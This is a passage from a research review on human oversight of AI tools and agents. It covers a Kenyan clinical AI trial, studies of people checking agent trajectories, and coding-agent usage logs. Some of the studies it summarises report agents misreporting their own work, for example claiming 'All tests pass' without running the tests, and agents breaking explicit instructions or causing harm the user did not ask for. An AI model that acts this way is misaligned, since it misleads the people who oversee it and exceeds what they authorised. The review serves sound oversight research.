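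By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 13,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering by officer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.55% (an odds ratio of 0.77). The researchers had multiplied their planned sample size by 1.5 to allow for this clustering. The same adjustment here gives a total of about 40,000 patients across both groups.

Estimates of the sample size needed for other goals are even higher. Michigan Public reports that Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial article puts the number at more than 100,000 for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death.

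The confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more, so a large harm is unlikely, as is a benefit much larger than 13 per 1,000. The trial could rule out very little about deaths and hospitalisations, which affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Missing patients also matter more when failures are rare, and the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other.

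### Better notes without better outcomes

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, officers had higher odds of getting a better rating on all three measures:

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

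If 60% of diagnoses had been good without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 72% were good with it, not that good diagnoses were 74% more common.

These gains took little extra time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although visits with the tool tended to be slightly longer overall. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower.

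The gap between ratings and outcomes may exist because most patients recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston makes this point about common conditions that clear up by themselves. If half of all treatment failures were unavoidable, a tool that prevented half of the others would lower the rate only from 2% to 1.5%. Follow-up also lasted only 14 days, and a heart defect like the one Njeri found could easily go unnoticed for longer.

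Another possibility is that the tool improved the records more than the care. The reviewers didn't know which officers had AI Consult, but officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the AI's words. The trial also found no significant improvement in several decisions, including antibiotic use for fever and treatment of high blood pressure. But some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real effect.

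*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, supports this second explanation. In the study, 21 health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. Doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which plan was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections showed no significant increase in the number of cases detected. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to ask or record. The Nigerian health workers had different training and used a different tool, so the results may not apply directly to Penda.

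### The audit of 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts, judging whether the advice was sound, whether the officer followed it and whether that decision was justified. The panel rated 494 pieces of advice definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, together about 92%. It rated 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. The flow diagram that Agweyu and colleagues published shows where this figure comes from:

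| Officer's response | Justified | Unjustified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Partial adherence accounts for 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, or 68%. If the panel had accepted every case of partial adherence, the unjustified share would have been 22.9% instead of 71.6%. The 71.6% figure is therefore not the share of alerts that officers wrongly rejected.

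Partial adherence can mean different things. Suppose an alert recommends repeating a temperature reading, ordering a malaria test and stopping an antibiotic. An officer who does the first two but leaves the patient on an unnecessary antibiotic has ignored an important part of the advice, while one who skips only the malaria test because the clinic can't perform it has probably acted sensibly. Scoring each recommendation separately would distinguish these cases.

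The diagram also shows how officers responded to good and bad advice:

| Officer's response | Safe advice (918) | Unsafe advice (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 (20%) | 9 (21%) |
| Followed partly | 532 (58%) | 16 (38%) |
| Not followed | 206 (22%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers completely rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. If only complete rejection counts as an override, their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5, better than chance. If partial adherence also counts, they overrode 79% of unsafe advice and 80% of safe advice, and d′ falls to about zero. Whether officers could tell safe from unsafe advice therefore depends on how researchers classify partial adherence, and with only 42 unsafe alerts, neither estimate is precise.

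The clearest evidence of under-reliance is that officers completely rejected safe advice 206 times. The panel considered only 18 complete rejections justified, so it judged at least 188 of those 206 unjustified. But safe advice isn't always useful. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped only about half the time. The panel also worked from records and, unlike the officer, had not seen the patient. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

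An audit of the earlier, button-operated version found more worrying signs of over-reliance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those cases (58%), compared with 22% of cases where the advice was beneficial. However, a later check of the 37 most serious cases found that the model's advice had often supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. In those cases, the clinician kept an existing error rather than adopting a new one from the AI.

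### Errors without alerts and alerts without effects

The audit covered only red alerts, so it excludes yellow alerts like the one that led Njeri to the heart defect, and it can't show how many errors AI Consult missed. The 2025 study gives some idea of the missed errors, because its raters also judged visits where the model's final verdict was green. They found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits with a green verdict on the diagnosis, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those with a green verdict on the treatment.

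The audit also doesn't show what officers would have done without an alert. In the 2025 comparison group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts, 45–50% of visits started with a red alert but only about 40% ended with one. So some problems disappeared without any prompting, perhaps because the clinician hadn't finished the record when the model checked it. In an audit without a comparison group, those cases would look like clinicians following the AI's advice.

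## Experiments on checking an agent's trajectory

AI Consult checks a clinician's work, but with an agent, the person usually has to find the software's mistakes from whatever the interface shows. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people do this in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

### Checking while the agent works

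In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

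The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, and nobody did the tasks without it, so the counts are not failure rates for everyday use, but they do show that a person with full control of an agent can still end up with its mistakes.

The one failed pizza order involved a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually didn't scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on screen.

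### A guessed ticket price

The aquarium task was to work out how much two adults with children aged five and two would save with annual passes if they visited four times. A sensible plan is to look up the price of daily tickets, multiply by four and subtract the price of the passes. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

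Suppose a youth ticket costs $30 but the agent assumes $20. Over four visits, the agent underestimates the saving by $40. Every other step is right, so anyone who redoes the arithmetic gets the same wrong total. Nothing in the plan reveals the problem either, because most people would have chosen the same plan.

This kind of reasoning misled people in the second study too. Six of its 12 participants defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." In the third study, nine participants checked parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations, and people often missed errors elsewhere in the same run.

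### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a few sentences, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers made all three by hand. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also open the full trace.

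| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, did worst on wrong answers. However, each format had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier tasks. The percentages for wrong answers also represent only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 verdicts.

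Participants' comments help explain the ranking. They liked the list of assumptions because it pointed to choices the agent could have made differently, and one valued the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find. But some felt lost without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

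### Faster checking without more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant step and screenshot, and icons marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the usual trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the runs ended in a wrong answer. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use the web freely.

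| Measure | Usual trace | Redesigned trace | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

As in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, Hedges' g gives each difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the redesigned trace. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of these times, about 62 seconds, gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. A negative g here means that people took less time. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

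Counts calculated from the published averages show that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the usual trace and the redesigned one, so the over-reliance rate was 46% with each. The gain of four percentage points in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the usual trace. However, people who missed an error felt surer of their verdict with the redesigned trace.

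These results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants. A study of this size in which everyone tries both designs has 80% power only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Both comparisons also include only some of the verdicts, selected by whether the participant was right. The groups may therefore differ in their people and tasks, so randomisation no longer makes them comparable.

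Small studies are much better at discovering problems. If a problem affects 20% of users, it has a 93% chance of affecting at least one of 12 participants. The guessed ticket price and the missing cart item are solid evidence that such errors occur, even though nobody can say how common they are.

The icons may have encouraged false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. A safer design would show a tick only after an independent check, such as reading the number of items directly from the cart.

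### Missing information and silent errors

Many users read only the agent's closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the report referred to about 9% of the actions. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text and had never run them.

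Reports can reasonably leave out most actions, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, when agents departed from their stated plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. In the forecasting example, a report could mention the planned "data cleaning" and omit the deleted rows. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim such as "all tests pass" to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if no such action exists. They didn't study readers, so it is unclear how many errors this would help people catch. They also used a language model to match many of the claims to actions, and it was too lenient when judging whether the log supported a claim, which would make the reports look more complete than they were.

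People check more carefully when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that failed automatic checks, or code with a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran only generic checks, never produced evidence that would expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had. Evaluations should therefore report visible failures and silent defects separately.

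### Editing plans and approving actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether giving people more control over an agent makes them more careful. In the experiment, 248 people recruited online used an agent in a simulated environment to do six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could approve or change each action, one could do both and one could do neither.

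| What the person controlled | Trust matched the plan's quality | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 54% |
| Actions only | 50% | 53% |
| Plan only | 50% | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 50% | 56% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Trust counted as matching a plan's quality if participants trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted any other plan. Half of the original plans were sound and half were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed ones and about 13% the sound ones, so their distrust was unrelated to quality. He and colleagues suspect that the clear, logical layout made flawed plans convincing.

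Control helped in some tasks and did harm in others, which the averages don't show. In a currency task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent then carried out only one of them. None of the people who were unable to edit the plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, control over actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. But editing also made good plans worse. In a task that involved setting an alarm, the success rate fell from 95% with no control to 75% when people could edit only the plan.

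One weakness of the trust measure is that it depends on the plan's rating and not on the agent's result. People who trusted the flawed plan for paying the credit card bill were counted as wrong, even though the agent got the right result 78% of the time without help. People who trusted the travel plan were counted as right because the plan had a perfect rating, but it led to a correct result only 6% of the time without help. Trust in the final results was correct about 65% of the time, and control made no significant difference to that either.

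People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. With a better agent, users would have fewer flawed plans to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse, so asking them to edit every plan may be a poor use of their time.

### Five barriers in commercial agents

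Experiments with prepared tasks don't show how people cope with a product they have never used. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people think aloud while using two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal development. The researchers identified five barriers:

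| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Users don't know what the agent can do | A user gives the first step of a task, and the agent treats it as the whole task |
| The agent needs trust that it hasn't earned | A user doesn't want to hand over a Google password |
| The agent doesn't adapt to different ways of working | Users want to pause it or make small edits themselves |
| Communication takes too much effort | Logs go by faster than anyone can read them |
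| The agent doesn't recognise its own limits | Operator freezes on a slide-making website without an error message |

Fourteen of the 31 participants had at least one operational error. Many users didn't recognise Operator's failures as failures, and some blamed their own prompts or their computer's settings. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Participants still gave most combinations of task and agent good or excellent usability scores, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a user would notice a mistake. They were new to agents and the tasks were simple, so novelty may have raised the scores.

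Participants also disagreed about how much the agent should show. Some ignored the logs and waited for the result, some enjoyed following the agent's reasoning, and others found the stream of text exhausting. Since no single level of detail will suit all of them, the agent could offer a short overview with details on request.

### When the right answer changes

These error counts all depend on someone deciding what a correct answer is. In the first Microsoft study, participants kept changing their minds about this. They added dishes after seeing the menu, asked for a different file format, or wanted to compare several vendors after one restaurant's site failed. One noticed that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough".

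The aquarium task had several defensible answers. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest price or weekend prices. Washington residents paid less, but the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. For a children's museum in the same city, it assumed the family were residents. In both cases it took the path with the fewest clicks. If answers were graded against one set of assumptions, a careful user who chose another would be marked wrong.

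Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their criteria to each participant's changes, and scored the two versions separately when someone changed the plan after the first final answer. With this approach, users can turn a failure into a success by lowering their standards. A forecasting study could have analysts write down their requirements before the run and record every later change and the reason for it, then score the result against both the original and revised requirements. If a forecast meets only the revised requirements, the analyst may have come to understand the problem better or may have settled for what the agent produced, and the recorded reasons would help graders tell which.

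A correct result may not satisfy the user either. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send email. The students trusted the agent least when it wrote to a professor (3.1 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve actions beforehand (4.65). They regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the output as successful. An evaluation could therefore score separately whether each action stayed within what the user had authorised. Usage logs can help to show how often people use approval controls in real products.

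### How well reviewers agree on the faulty step

To measure when users catch an error, researchers need to know where it began. Several recent projects have asked people to mark errors in trajectories, mostly to test tools that mark them automatically.

Judging whether a whole run succeeded is relatively easy. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged runs by three computer-using agents, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 89% to 99% of the runs, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. Finding the step where a run went wrong is much harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues asked 22 computer science graduate students to find the earliest decisive error in failed runs averaging 156 steps. Pairs of reviewers chose the same step 40% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. These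 reviewers had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew that every run had failed.

Part of the problem is defining where an error starts. Suppose the forecasting agent plans at step 2 to "remove incomplete records" and deletes the early rows at step 6. One reviewer may blame the plan and another the code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the instruction if the instruction already contains it. *TrajAudit* (2026), in which experienced developers marked coding runs, counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so a bad idea that the agent considers and drops is not an error.

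Other projects report higher agreement, but they often gave reviewers an easier job. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a language model drafted the labels and two people checked them. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had three data scientists with over ten years of experience judge errors that models had already flagged. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) also started from a model's verdict, about invented information in industrial workflows. By contrast, reviewers for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) chose the critical step, and those for *TRAIL* (2025) went through every step and marked all the errors. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in the table correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but can handle more than two reviewers.

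| Source | Agreement | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, coding | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 | |
| *Failure as a Process* | Cohen's kappa 0.78 to 0.94 | |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha 0.78 | 20 to 30 minutes |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | 60% to 65% | 8 to 12 minutes |
| *TRAIL* | 5% to 6% of steps revised on review | 110 to 120 minutes |

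Two reviewers who start from the same draft may agree because both accepted its mistakes, much as the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial leaned towards the doctor's answer after seeing it. Pisupati and colleagues' reviewers looked only at flagged errors, so their work can't show how many errors the models missed. Their agreement figure comes from just 15 runs. The coding figure for *TRAJDEBUG* leaves out the 24 runs, out of 110, in which no two of the three reviewers picked the same step. *TRAIL* reports the share of labels that later reviewers changed, which doesn't measure agreement between people working independently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later criticised *TRAIL*'s labels for marking related errors in inconsistent places.

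Careful marking also takes a lot of time. At two hours per run, two experts would need a combined 200 hours to mark 50 forecasting runs. If they disagreed by 20 steps about where an error occurred, researchers couldn't tell whether an analyst had intervened promptly or late. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know which step each one is in. For natural errors, researchers can accept a range of steps, or record only whether the user caught the error before the run ended.

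### From everyday users to domain experts

Most participants in the user studies were technology staff, students or people recruited online, and few of the tasks needed specialist knowledge. Experts should do better when their training helps them recognize an error. Someone who sells aquarium tickets would probably have questioned the guessed price. In the aneurysm study, false alarms made trainees less certain but did not affect the certainty of the most experienced radiologists.

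Expertise helps less when the trace doesn't show the evidence. A forecaster can't object to deleted rows they never see, and a chef would have been no better at noticing that the cart held fewer items than the log listed. Experts also don't always look for the evidence when it is available. In Ma and colleagues' study, most of the self-rated experts who trained a model missed the data leak in it. Experts are therefore likely to make the kinds of mistake found in these experiments too, but the rates could be quite different.

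Technology staff may also be better than doctors or architects at reading an agent's log. Many participants in the third Microsoft study checked an answer by doing the task themselves, which took a few minutes. An analyst who checked a forecast that way would spend half an hour rebuilding it, and would have little reason to use the agent.

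## Usage logs and surveys from deployed agents

Usage logs record what people do with agents in their own work, whereas people in an experiment check an agent because researchers have asked them to. The logs also cover far more people than any trial. Most published logs come from coding agents.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could switch this off and let it work without asking. They could also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from the moment it starts working until it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new users with people who had used the agent for hundreds of sessions:

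| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Both can rise together because refusing permission stops an action before it starts, while interrupting stops it once the agent is running. Suppose the forecasting agent is about to delete the early rows. An analyst who approves actions one by one can override the agent by refusing permission, without interrupting it. An analyst who has switched off the permission requests has to notice the deletion and override the agent by interrupting the run.

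This switch could account for the whole increase, but only if users interrupt far more often with auto-approval than without it. If sessions have equal numbers of turns, the rates would have to be about 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without. If the gap is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more often within at least one of the two modes.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. If their trust is well placed, auto-approval should rise most where the agent is reliable, but these averages don't show whether it does. The pattern also has other explanations.

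Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. But harder tasks don't necessarily get closer supervision. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

The people who keep using the agent may also have differed from other users from the start. Suppose 80 of 100 new users auto-approve 15% of their sessions and interrupt 4% of turns, while the other 20 auto-approve 40% and interrupt 9%. The averages are 20% and 5%. If only the second group reaches 750 sessions, the averages rise to 40% and 9% without anyone changing their behaviour. The study covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

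Anthropic (2026) studied learning curves among users of its Claude models. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 points more often on the same kind of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, but Anthropic notes that early adopters may differ from later ones and that the data leave out people who had given up. Following the same users over time would help separate these explanations.

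Default settings also affect how often users approve actions manually. New users in the study started with permission requests switched on, so some of the later rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to an "auto mode", in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so a fall in manual approvals after that date is weak evidence that users trust the agent more.

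Not all interruptions are overrides. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step alone.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The company suspects that many people click through without reading, which it calls approval fatigue.

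Researchers can't confirm this from the approval rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. So does a user who refuses 30 at random, but that user will catch only about one of the harmful requests. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, as in the two-by-two table of right and wrong outputs.

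Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they don't approve everything. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to list files, and a user may reject a plan just to change a detail.

Users also see only a selected set of permission requests. About half of the users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of all sessions started with permission requests turned off. As people pre-approve routine commands, unusual ones should make up a larger share of the remaining requests. If the approval rate still stays at 97%, people could be becoming less careful.

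An experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects.

### Expertise and success in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines whether people who know more about a task get better results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had no test scores or job records, so Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale. It based the rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

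The rating applies to the task, not the person. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and spot a case it gets wrong.

Claude also judged whether each person had achieved their goal. For a "verified success", the transcript also had to contain firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence of a problem, such as an error or a frustrated user.

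| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone except novices) |

These figures compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad kind of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

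However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, which could create part of the link between them. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. A session that goes smoothly may also make its user look more skilled. The figures for partial success don't depend on tests in the same way, but smooth sessions could still bias them. A stronger study would test users' knowledge beforehand and have independent experts grade the results.

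Experts' prompts also led to more actions, about 12 each compared with five for novices. Longer turns give people more chances to interrupt. If a user has a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they will interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 11% of 12-action turns. Expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users also have longer turns, their higher interruption rate may not mean they watch more closely.

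### Corrections in recorded coding sessions

Outside researchers can rarely see a company's logs, but some developers publish their own. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a recording tool. The tool links each session to the code the developer finally saved, so the researchers could trace what happened to the agent's lines.

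Of all the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into the saved version. People deleted about 30%, and the agent or the person rewrote most of the rest. Excluding lines that the agent itself replaced, the survival rate is 65.4%. In an earlier release of the data, the overall rate was 44.3%, but the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases, so the increase may not be due only to better agents.

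High survival doesn't necessarily mean good code. Where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where the person wrote some too. But an automatic scanner raised 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Baumann and colleagues note that people who leave the coding to the agent may simply check less. The warnings are not confirmed weaknesses, and a single rule accounted for a third of them.

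Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The pushback figure is a rough estimate. Two people who labelled a sample agreed well (a kappa of 0.83), but the language model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels only 67% of the time, and 79% when judging only whether a message was pushback at all. Pushback also includes users changing their minds, which doesn't mean the agent made a mistake.

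Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what people objected to. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions, some of them from the first release of *SWE-chat*. An episode could have more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27% |
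| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |

Many of these problems would be hard to detect with a benchmark that only tests the finished code. About 90% of the episodes created extra work or reduced trust but caused no irreversible damage. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% needed an explicit correction from the developer. That figure is a poor measure of how often agents fix their own mistakes, because the researchers counted a problem only if the developer had objected to it, and only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution.

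The pushback counts in both studies miss people who fix the code without telling the agent, although *SWE-chat* does record their edits. *SWE-chat* completely misses failures in which the developer abandons all of the agent's work, because those sessions never reach the public record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73 out of 100 to 59 if a further 20% of sessions had ended this way.

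### Merged and rejected code changes

Public software projects provide another record of acceptance, because maintainers decide whether to merge each pull request. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports acceptance rates from 45% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Comparing these rates can mislead, because people use the agents for different work and in different projects.

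*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows how much the choice of project matters. It compares changes to code that sets up servers and networks:

| Who wrote the change | Merged | Difference from people, all projects | Difference from people, same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | | |
| Agents, not disclosed | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Agents, disclosed | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |

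Undisclosed agent changes are accepted more often than human ones overall but less often within the same project, probably because people used these agents more in projects that accept most changes. A similar reversal probably occurred in the Kenyan trial.

The gap in merge rates between agents and people seems to arise when someone else reviews the work. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), third parties approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Projects then merged 95% of the agents' approved requests and 96% of the people's. Without third-party approval, projects merged 12% of agents' requests and 61% of people's, mostly because people merged their own work.

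Acceptance doesn't always involve a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71% of agents' pull requests, but in 58% of those, all the reviewers were agents too. About 30% of agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which 61% had no recorded human review. These figures probably understate human checking, because a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment.

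Rejection does not always mean that the agent failed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes and attributed 36% to agent failure and 31% to other causes, such as the project's workflow. The remaining 33% had no visible reason. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 68% of the sampled pull requests lacked clear feedback. Counting every rejection as a correct override would therefore exaggerate how often agents are wrong.

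Tracking what happens to the code later is a better test, though a slower one. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 projects over a year. Developers removed agents' code at about the same rate as people's, but the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agents' code. Other studies reach different conclusions, partly because they follow the code for different periods and compare it with different human code.

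### What logs cannot show

Logs don't record how a task would have gone without the agent. METR (2026) tried to estimate this from the transcripts of seven of its technical staff. It found that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it, depending on the person. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because people choose tasks that suit the agent and might never have done some of them without it.

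Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison can't show whether the mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the risk of the task. The flagged sessions also may not represent the rest.

Logs also rarely record whether each approval or override was right. A company can find out by having experts audit a sample, as the researchers did with alerts in Kenya. With a 97% approval rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 30 refusals, so the auditors should sample approvals and refusals separately, then weight the results by how common each is. Audits would take more work in other fields than in software, where running the code reveals many mistakes. Anthropic notes that checking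 an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

### METR's survey of technical workers

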